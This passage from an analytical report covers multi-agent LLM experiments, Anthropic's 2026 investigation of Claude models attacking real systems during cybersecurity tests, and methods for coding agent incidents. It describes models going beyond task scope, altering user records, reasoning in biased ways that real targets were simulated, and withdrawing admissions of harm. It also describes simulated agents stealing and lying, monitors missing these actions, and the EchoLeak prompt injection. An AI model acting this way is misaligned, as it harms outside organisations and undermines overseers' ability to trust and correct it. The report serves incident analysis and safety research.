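| A match, then a failure | Switch to the partner's name | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two failures, having tried both names | Return to the name it tried first | 84.8% | 45.1% |

An agent with no preference would have the same figure in both columns. Averaged over all eight histories, the agent chose M 56.3% of the time. Agents that had played more rounds therefore chose M more often. This gave their partners more successes with M, and the group gradually shifted towards M.

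The researchers present this as a bias that emerges in the group even when individuals have none, which is true only of individuals with empty memories. In the table, a single agent with a history makes biased choices. Interaction produced the histories, and the model's own tendencies determined how it responded to them. In this report's terms, the group bias is closer to amplified behaviour, although nobody would have found the underlying tendency by testing the agents only before they had played.

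### Whether the agents already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections to the study. One concerns a rule in the study's code, taken from the standard naming game, that cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched. They argue that this rule makes later matches on that name more likely, so it is trivial that agents keep choosing it.

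Critics' main objection is that the models may have read about such games in training, since social scientists have written a great deal about how conventions form. A model that recognises the game could behave as the literature says players behave. The group's agreement would then repeat known results, but the record would look the same as if the agents had formed the convention by interacting.

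Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by showing its rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the rules resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. The models were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did predict this. Barrie and Törnberg argue that replacing the letters with obscure symbols would not help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable.

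In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the game. They point out that it treats all names alike, so it can't explain why groups favour some of them. Their choice data also weaken the objection, since a Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched on Q still chose M 0.3% of the time. The other name therefore remained available, at least in those tests.

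To check whether the models were just repeating their training data, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked them whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. The advice to stick with the first successful name makes sense for two players, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. The researchers also cite experiments in which they planted agents that always used a rival name. The whole group switched once these agents made up a large enough share of it, from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the name. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established name without any planted agents. A model that was only repeating a textbook outcome should have kept the established name.

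The reply is convincing about the group's final choice, because an agent could not have learned from its training text which of ten equivalent letters the other 23 were using. It is less convincing about the agents' individual strategy. They nearly always repeated a name that had worked and, after one failure, switched to the partner's name. Models could easily have learned both habits from text about games or ordinary writing about how people get along. The reply also argues that a model may recognise a game and still respond only to the prompt, but concedes that this is difficult to test conclusively.

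Researchers could test whether agreement requires interaction by replacing the partner's choices in each agent's history with random ones and keeping the rest of every prompt the same. If the agents still converged on one letter, a shared preference would explain it, as with "A". To test whether the agents were recalling research, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one of them without any literature on coordination games and conventions, and have both play. If the copies behaved alike, recalling that literature would not be necessary for the behaviour. This second test would settle the dispute, but it is expensive. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing an entirely new game instead, though they acknowledge that it would be hard to find one that is also useful for understanding human behaviour.

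### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

A larger experiment gave agents even less guidance. Öz (2026) reported on it in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, and the research appeared in Science Advances as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The paper's lead author, Giordano De Marzo, also led one of the Moltbook studies. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), set out the method.

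Half the agents started with one arbitrary option and half with the other. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the other agents' current choices, and asked it to choose an option. Agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. The software randomly swapped the two labels between steps to cancel out any preference for either label.

Let m be the majority's lead, so that a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose the leading option closely followed

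P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Physicists use the same equation for atoms lining up in a magnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and it sometimes went against small majorities.

With β = 0.5, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 55% of the time, so the lead shrinks. With β = 3.75, it does so 82% of the time, and the lead grows. The dividing line is β = 1. Complete agreement requires more, because one agent in a large group may still break ranks. Near unanimity, the expected number of dissenters in a round is roughly

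N × e^(−2β),

where N is the size of the group. This falls below one when β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N, which is the threshold the researchers give. For 1,000 agents, β has to be about 3.5.

For most models β fell as the group grew, which capped the size of group that could agree. The cap was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence at that scale is limited, since the coordination times for GPT-4 Turbo include only one run with 1,000 agents.

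The group's contribution is unusually easy to identify here. Each choice comes from a single agent reading a list, so researchers could measure β by showing invented lists to one agent and then predict what a group would do. The agents need to interact to reach agreement, because without the list each would choose at random, but the agreement follows from a tendency that every agent already has.

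The prompt may have encouraged that tendency. It called the other agents "friends" and contained only their opinions, so the models had little else to base a choice on. The strongest models behaved much the same when the researchers reworded the prompt, including when it said "people" instead. Using meaningful labels for the options made a bigger difference. When the labels were "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that they did not reliably join even a unanimous group.

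De Marzo told Öz that individually well-behaved agents can settle into collectively bad states through conformity alone. That may be true, but this experiment did not test it, because it had no right or wrong answers. De Marzo also described the result more modestly, as "a basic ingredient" and not as evidence that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the company Emergence AI that was far closer to real deployment and much harder to interpret. The company ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and tools. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents had long-term memory, live news and more than 120 tools, and could pass laws by vote. Their energy ran down constantly, and an agent died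 if its energy reached zero.

| Model | Alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arsons | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate, with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, all dead in about 4 days | 183 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | None, all dead within 7 days | 2 | None |
| Mixture | 3 of 10 | 352 or 237 | The most, with the most disagreement |

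The crime totals come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which gives 352 crimes for the mixed town. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference.

Crime totals are also a poor way to compare towns that lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but both towns averaged about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's agents also failed to keep themselves alive, so their low crime total may only reflect how little they did. Claude's agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to have no credits, the town's currency, when the records showed that it had some.

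The company ran each configuration "several times" but doesn't say how many, and it reports figures from one representative run of each. It says the general pattern was the same across runs, but outsiders can't judge how much the numbers varied. Having ten agents in a town doesn't make up for the unreported runs, because the agents influence one another, and a single theft can set off a chain of retaliation. Akkil and colleagues therefore make no statistical claims about which model is better, although the headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest.

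### How much the setup shaped the crimes

The instructions made some of the crime in these towns likely. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, though it also described physical violence as criminal. It explained how to steal credits in a passage that also described stealing as illegal and risky. The agent acting as conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations.

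Shared instructions can't by themselves explain why the towns differed, but the conditions were not quite identical. Each agent's prompt named the model that powered it, so Grok's agents were told they were Grok, and a model might behave in line with its reputation. The company also used a version of Grok with reasoning switched off, and left each model on its developer's default settings.

Outside criticism has been limited. The newsletter aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, praised the experiment as an advance but noted the engineered tools and incentives, the small number of agents and the lack of an independent audit. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, conceded in an interview with Mishra that prompts, memory, tools and incentives all matter, but maintained that the choice of model played a major role.

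Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Verdict reports that the company builds agent systems for businesses, and that Nitta used the results to argue that such systems need mathematically verified limits, which the company is developing. The experiment did not test those limits, so it can't show that they would have worked better.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to the agents having had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because Grok's town collapsed in four days and the paper describes Gemini's crimes as accumulating at a nearly constant rate.

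Claude's agents committed crimes only in the mixed town, and the company claims this shows that agents pick up bad habits from other models. Claude's agents there committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose role was to take risks. An agent with the same role and model committed none in the all-Claude town, so the other models may have influenced the agent in the mixed town, but the evidence is one agent in one reported run.

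Grok's agents seemed to behave better in the mixed town, where crimes fell from 4.6% of their actions to 0.4%, but the higher figure covers all ten roles and the lower one only three. Roles or chance events can matter a lot, since two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of its 237 crimes, while the third committed three. The paper suggests that growing restraint might explain why crime there levelled off, but a simpler possible explanation is that most of the agents had died. Mira had also voted to remove itself and, according to Verdict, its partner, after both had turned to arson.

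### Separating interaction from the model

None of the towns had a lone agent as a baseline, so comparing the towns can't show how much of the crime came from interaction. The invented figures below, for the share of tasks in which office agents send unapproved refunds, show why a baseline matters.

| | Alone, with no notes | Alone, with notes recorded from a group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11% | 12% | 12% |
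| Model B | 1% | 11% | 12% |
| Model C | 1% | 1% | 12% |

The three models send refunds for different reasons, although they look the same when observed only in groups. Model A sends refunds whatever the others do, model B copies what it reads, and model C sends refunds only when the exchange is live. Replacing the model might help with A, and clearing the shared notes would help with B, but C's problem would appear only in a test of the whole group.

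The naming game comes closest to filling in all three columns, because the researchers tested agents with empty memories, agents with set histories and complete groups. De Marzo and colleagues' design also separates the two effects, since one agent's response to a list predicts what the group does. Emergence AI filled in only the last column. Its single-model towns show that changing the model changes a group's outcome, but the difference could come from the model's own habits, how its agents treat one another, or both. Moltbook also filled in only the last column, and its mixture of models and owners' instructions is unknown. Riedl's shuffled data can be used after a group has finished to test whether the agents' actions were connected, but they can't show what each agent would have done alone.

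The mixed town is a useful start because it changes the agents around an agent while keeping its model the same. To make the test fair, Emergence AI would also need to keep each agent's role the same and run both towns many times. It could also place one Claude agent among scripted residents that steal and start fires at a fixed rate, whatever the agent does. If the agent began stealing there, being surrounded by crime would be enough to cause it. If it stole only among agents that could respond to it, the cause would be their interaction.

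## How the first diagnosis of the 2026 Claude incidents was revised

Each run in the 2026 Claude incidents involved a single model working alone, so interaction between agents played no part. (In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident that July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages without permission under reduced safeguards, and 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.) Anthropic also had complete records of the runs and could restart its models from any point in them, but it still had to revise its first explanation after about six weeks.

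### The July and September explanations

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking skills with exercises in which the model must retrieve secret information from a fictional target. In the runs that went wrong, Anthropic had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and they got into the systems of real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in late July.

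Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a week after starting the review. It described three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models believed, falsely but arguably reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It still criticised how far Claude Mythos 5 had gone, and was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognising that its target was real.

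In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

| Model | What happened to its task | How it regarded the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Its plan led outside the exercise | Mostly as simulated | Time ran out |
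| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not solve the exercise, then found a real company with nearly the same name | As real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, it lost access |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | As other contestants' targets | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | As part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

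The incidents caused real harm. Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies, and entered one company's live database. Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered user records.

Anthropic still regarded the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but it now also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

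### Four ways to examine a recorded run

The July account relied heavily on the reasoning the models wrote between actions. That reasoning doesn't include everything that influences a model, and the reasons it does include can be wrong.

Investigators can also cut the record off at some point and ask the model a question, such as whether its actions could affect anyone outside the exercise. Anthropic found that the answers depended on the wording of the question, and a model may be as biased when it answers as it was when it acted.

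Anthropic used two interpretability tools, which do not rely on the model's own account. One describes the model's internal activity in a paragraph of ordinary language, but the description can contain made-up details. The other measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. It gives only single words, which are hard to interpret.

Anthropic also used resampling, in which it restarted Claude from edited records. A second model simulated the results of Claude's actions, so the simulation may not have been convincing. The records still contained Claude's earlier misconduct, which Claude may simply have continued.

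Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is odd here, because taking written reasoning at face value led to the mistakes in the July account. Resampling is better suited to finding causes. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient should distort both sides of a comparison about equally.

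### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing separate copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said this of only three results, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and taken no view on the rest.

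The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model was working on its task and sometimes stated no view. Those cases don't explain the gap, because when the original model did state a view, it chose "real" only about 1.5% of the time.

A better objection is that the copies had less reason to expect a simulation. Anthropic had told the original model that it had no internet access, and part of its surroundings really was simulated. A careful reasoner would therefore have started out doubtful and changed its mind as the evidence accumulated. Bayes' rule describes how:

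odds of "real" after n pieces of evidence = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Each r is the number of times likelier that piece of evidence is on the real internet than in a simulation. Suppose the model began 99% sure of a simulation, and each piece was only twice as likely on the real internet. After seven pieces the odds would be

(1/99) × 2⁷ ≈ 1.3,

which is slightly in favour of "real". The actual evidence was not independent, since one very elaborate replica could explain a lot of it at once. Even so, more evidence of this kind should not have made the model surer that it was in a simulation.

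Even so, as Mythos 5 worked on its plan, it became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic measured this by pausing the record at many points and asking the model. The share of answers acknowledging the possibility was about 88% shortly after the model settled on its plan, about 15% by action 250, and near zero when it carried out the plan at around action 1,400. The share rose again to about 40% after the scaffold replaced the earlier record with a summary for the second time. It had fallen after the first summary, so the contents of the summaries may have mattered as much as the evidence.

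Other results suggest that the model's stated certainty was not entirely sincere. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

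The interpretability evidence is weaker. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool that writes paragraphs produced a signal that the surroundings were real. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces the signal by mistake. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

### What made Mythos 5 stop

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed the setting was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic edited the record just before the model committed to its plan, adding hints that the setting was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as without the hints. Hints that the setting was fake made no clear difference either.

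The model's belief still mattered. When Anthropic added one line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original course in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It therefore avoided targets it knew were real but carried on when it only suspected they were. That is a failure of caution, which a model could have even if it weighed the evidence perfectly.

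Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It inserted the reminder at different distances from the point where the model resumed.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped at once |
|---|---|
| Last thing before the model resumed | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

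Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity influences it more than the instruction does. But if the turns after the reminder were copied unchanged from the original run, the edited record would show the model already ignoring the reminder up to three times, a pattern it may well continue. In a live run, a model that stops nine times out of ten when it reads the reminder would seldom reach those later turns.

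The difference matters for choosing a fix, because Anthropic had suggested in July that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions. To test whether an instruction loses its effect over a run that long, Anthropic would have to give the instruction at the start, before any misconduct, and let the model work normally.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

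When Anthropic inserted questions during the attack, Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that the company it had found was real, but also answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation. It assumed that the organisers had arranged this, because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched.

The resampling experiments confirmed that permission mattered more to Opus 4.7 than reality did. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version.

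| What Anthropic added to the record | Any contact with the real system | Attempts to change it, get past its controls or scan it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was a long-standing business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A firm message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 attacked far less when it had a small sign that it lacked authorisation, whereas Mythos 5 hardly responded to small signs that its surroundings were real. These results exaggerate the difference between the models, because Anthropic gave them different hints. Opus 4.7 also did not respond to evidence that its surroundings were real, and Mythos 5 usually obeyed a reminder about scope if the reminder came last. A fairer comparison would give both models both kinds of hint in the same position.

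The same misconfiguration had produced two different mistakes. Telling Opus 4.7 that its target was real would not have helped, because it had already recognised this. It needed to consider who had given permission, but its reasoning raised that question only 1.5% of the time in replays. When Anthropic asked it this question directly, it answered every time that it had no authorisation.

Resampling also undermined the hopeful part of the July account. The internal research model had stopped after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its original decision may have been lucky. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 200 actions would be

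1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%.

But if the decisions were closely linked, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The tentative conclusion in July that more advanced models respond better had relied on a single run of this model.

### A second incident, with internet access allowed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests of several models. In ten of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, which leaves one of the 79 runs with other models. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so this behaviour can occur without an accidentally open connection.

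Investigators at AISI then used resampling to study the worst case, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it resume the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

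This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line ended the original course of action. The results may differ because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the result the model had just received, while AISI's edits were in a long summary that still described an attack in progress. This explanation also fits Anthropic's finding about the reminder, although the two teams worked with different incidents.

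Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Weaker Claude models used fewer, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. The investigators call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm this.

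AISI and Anthropic shared their findings while they worked, so their studies are not fully independent. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident and agreed to give METR, which evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

### How much the guardrails explain

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets the incidents as a failure in the supply chain for AI testing rather than four separate model failures. There is a good case for this, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. The company had also switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard when testing what a model can do, and had not said which systems were in scope.

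The models behaved differently with the same connection open, and AISI's runs also differed sharply between models. The open connection was necessary for Anthropic's incidents but does not fully explain them. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but that the actions were more severe than it had expected.

Anthropic says that its product safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents, and its September tests largely support this. Its cybersecurity filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even with only the models' actions as input, the filters flagged more than 40% of turns, and a single flag is enough to end a session. However, they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. The filters would have prevented the harm by stopping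 the whole exercise, so the tests don't show that they can distinguish authorised from unauthorised hacking.

Anthropic tested the filters for its general-release models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that vetted customers can use models of this class with looser safeguards, so the result may not apply to those customers.

Two other safeguards were less effective. One reviews each action that an agent proposes in Claude Code. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. The other reviews records after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's claims about a simulation and rated the actions as posing no risk to anyone. When the model's written reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. Always removing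 the reasoning would not solve the problem, since this monitor probably caught the internal model's attack only because the model had written about the harm it caused.

The missing guardrail that would have been easiest to add may have been a working way for the model to end its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task as soon as it found that its target was unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The model then looked for other targets, and tried to end the task seven more times during the run. Anthropic later gave the internal research model a working way to end its task without penalty, and the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In replays from a later point, after the model had reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the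 time. This option therefore seems to work best before the model has produced a reason to continue.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic looked in its training for a single cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one. In some flawed practice tasks on simulated websites, the intended solution was unavailable, and models justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. The models were right that the websites were simulated, but the habit could be dangerous if they carried it into a real setting. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, which is evidence against the simple explanation that rewards steadily strengthened it.

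Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed to the incidents. The company had trained two versions, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for respecting limits, for example by accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Staff found the version trained without these tasks more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls that choice a mistake made on imperfect information.

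A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of these tasks. It then scored the severity of biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Version | Median score |
|---|---|
| Midway copy | 6 |
| Continued with more of these tasks | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4 |

This test changes the training and measures the result. OpenAI's accounts of the goblins and the sycophantic update include no such test. It used only 12 scenarios, each run five times. It also doesn't exactly recreate the original choice, because the new set of tasks was larger than the one Anthropic had left out. The released version had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which may make a model less likely to check whether it has permission.

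### A known tendency with greater reach

Anthropic maintains that the incidents were more serious cases of behaviour it already knew about. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had searched for users' login details during a task, and Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

To see how common such behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its scope. The company counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

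| Model | Runs with severe harm |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Anthropic presents Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as improvements. They did better than Mythos 5, but no better than most of the older models. The absolute rates of bad behaviour are probably too high, because another AI ran each scenario and tried to provoke it. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly said that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

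The table is good evidence that ability alone does not explain Mythos 5's behaviour. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests, yet it did severe harm less than half as often. The weakened-sandbox tests showed a similar fall from Mythos 5 to later models. The July account also says the models used only basic techniques against the real organisations. None of the incidents required a skill that earlier models clearly lacked, and the January incident involved an early version of a model several releases older than Mythos 5.

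Greater ability may still have made the tendency more harmful. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a model that loses track of its plan after an hour can't do this kind of damage. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, though its tests covered software and research tasks and were not hard enough to find the model's limits.

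The reasons models give for stopping are more direct evidence about reach. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and examined the runs in which the models did not complete an attack on an outsider. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and some others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If only obstacles hold a model back, making it more capable will make it more dangerous even if its propensities stay the same.

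AISI can't tell from its simulated runs whether the newer Claude models are less inclined to attack or are better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often.

On this evidence, the incidents look like a known tendency with greater reach, not a new capability. Anthropic replayed its older models from the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and all of them chose to go ahead less often than Mythos 5 did. That comparison covered a single turn, so it measured willingness, not whether an older model could have carried out the plan. To test that ability, Anthropic would have to run the older models from the beginning many times in a sealed environment that reproduces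 the real obstacles.

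## What collections of incidents can say about causes

Very few incidents get as much scrutiny as Anthropic gave the Claude incidents. Researchers who study hundreds of incidents usually read a short account of each one and assign it causes from a fixed list, which they call coding.

Coding many incidents can expose a pattern that no single firm would see. If 40 offices report unapproved refunds and 35 of them run the same version of one scaffold, somebody should test that scaffold, unless most offices use that version anyway. But coding loses detail. A code such as "agent exceeded its instructions" fits nearly every version of the refund email, and the coder may never see the log needed to tell those versions apart.

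### The records an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. The paper groups the causes of agent incidents into three classes. System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include training data, feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors belong to a particular deployment, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

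For the office agent's refund email, the framework would produce a list like this:

| Possible cause | Class | Record that would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt said to resolve complaints promptly | System | System prompt and its change log |
| Training rewarded closing complaints | System | Training documents and access to earlier versions of the model |
| "Sort this out" was ambiguous | Contextual | The clerk's exact words |
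| The mail tool could send as well as draft | Contextual | Tool version, permissions and settings |
| Another agent's note said "refund sent" | Contextual | Everything the model received before it acted |
| The agent knew the approval rule and sent the email anyway | Cognitive | Written reasoning and the sequence of actions |

The last row could be the result of any of several errors. The agent may have overlooked the rule, taken the clerk's request as approval, or considered asking and decided not to. It may also have meant to save a draft and used the wrong command. Written reasoning can help to tell these apart, but not reliably.

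To rerun the incident, an investigator also needs the exact model version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies. These records can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had agreements that it would keep nothing. If the customer queried the refund after six weeks, the firm might find only the email.

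EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use hidden instructions in an email to extract a user's private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The missing records matter because better labelling of outside text might fix the first fault without helping with the second.

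The framework generates hypotheses that investigators still have to test. It also lists only faults, so it has no natural category for a model that gets past a working check because it is more skilled than its predecessors. An investigator who used the list mechanically would probably record a weak guardrail and miss the new capability.

### Coding failures in groups of agents

Ezell and colleagues don't test whether two investigators using their framework would agree. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, measured agreement for their own list of 14 ways groups of agents fail. They built the list from 150 traces, which are records of a group working through a task, and then applied it to 1,642 traces, using a language model for most of the labelling.

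They report agreement as kappa, which discounts the agreement that coders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Human coders scored 0.88 for agreement corrected for chance on 15 traces, and the model scored 0.77. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, those scores correspond to agreement on 94% and about 89% of judgements. That is high, but 15 traces is a small sample for testing a method applied to more than a thousand.

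The 14 failure modes fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier version of the study, which used just over 200 traces and gave similar shares.

| Group | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, later "system design" | 41.8% | about 44% |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | about 32% |
| Checking the result | 21.3% | about 24% |

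The codes mostly describe what went wrong in the trace, so the 44% of failures in the system design group weren't necessarily caused by bad design. That group includes repeating a step and losing the conversation history, and a weak model might do either in a well-designed system. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the same symptom can have different root causes. Similarly, labelling a failure as one of coordination doesn't show that the same agents would have succeeded alone.

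Later work mostly narrows the range of systems these shares apply to. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of the failure modes it lists have no counterpart in the earlier list, and three of the earlier modes, including lost conversation history, don't arise. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures in a forecasting experiment to the earlier list, and one did not fit any single entry cleanly. Lists compiled by companies that run agents also differ, and their main categories include failed scheduled jobs and timeouts.

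*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets coders give one failure several labels, because causes can interact. Multiple labels describe joint causes, like those in the two-by-two example, better than shares that must add up to 100%. But the study examined only conversations that ended in a wrong answer. If agents skip a check in 40% of failed conversations and also in 40% of successful ones, skipping it probably isn't what causes the failures, but a collection of failures alone can't show this.

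### How METR chose its 44 incidents

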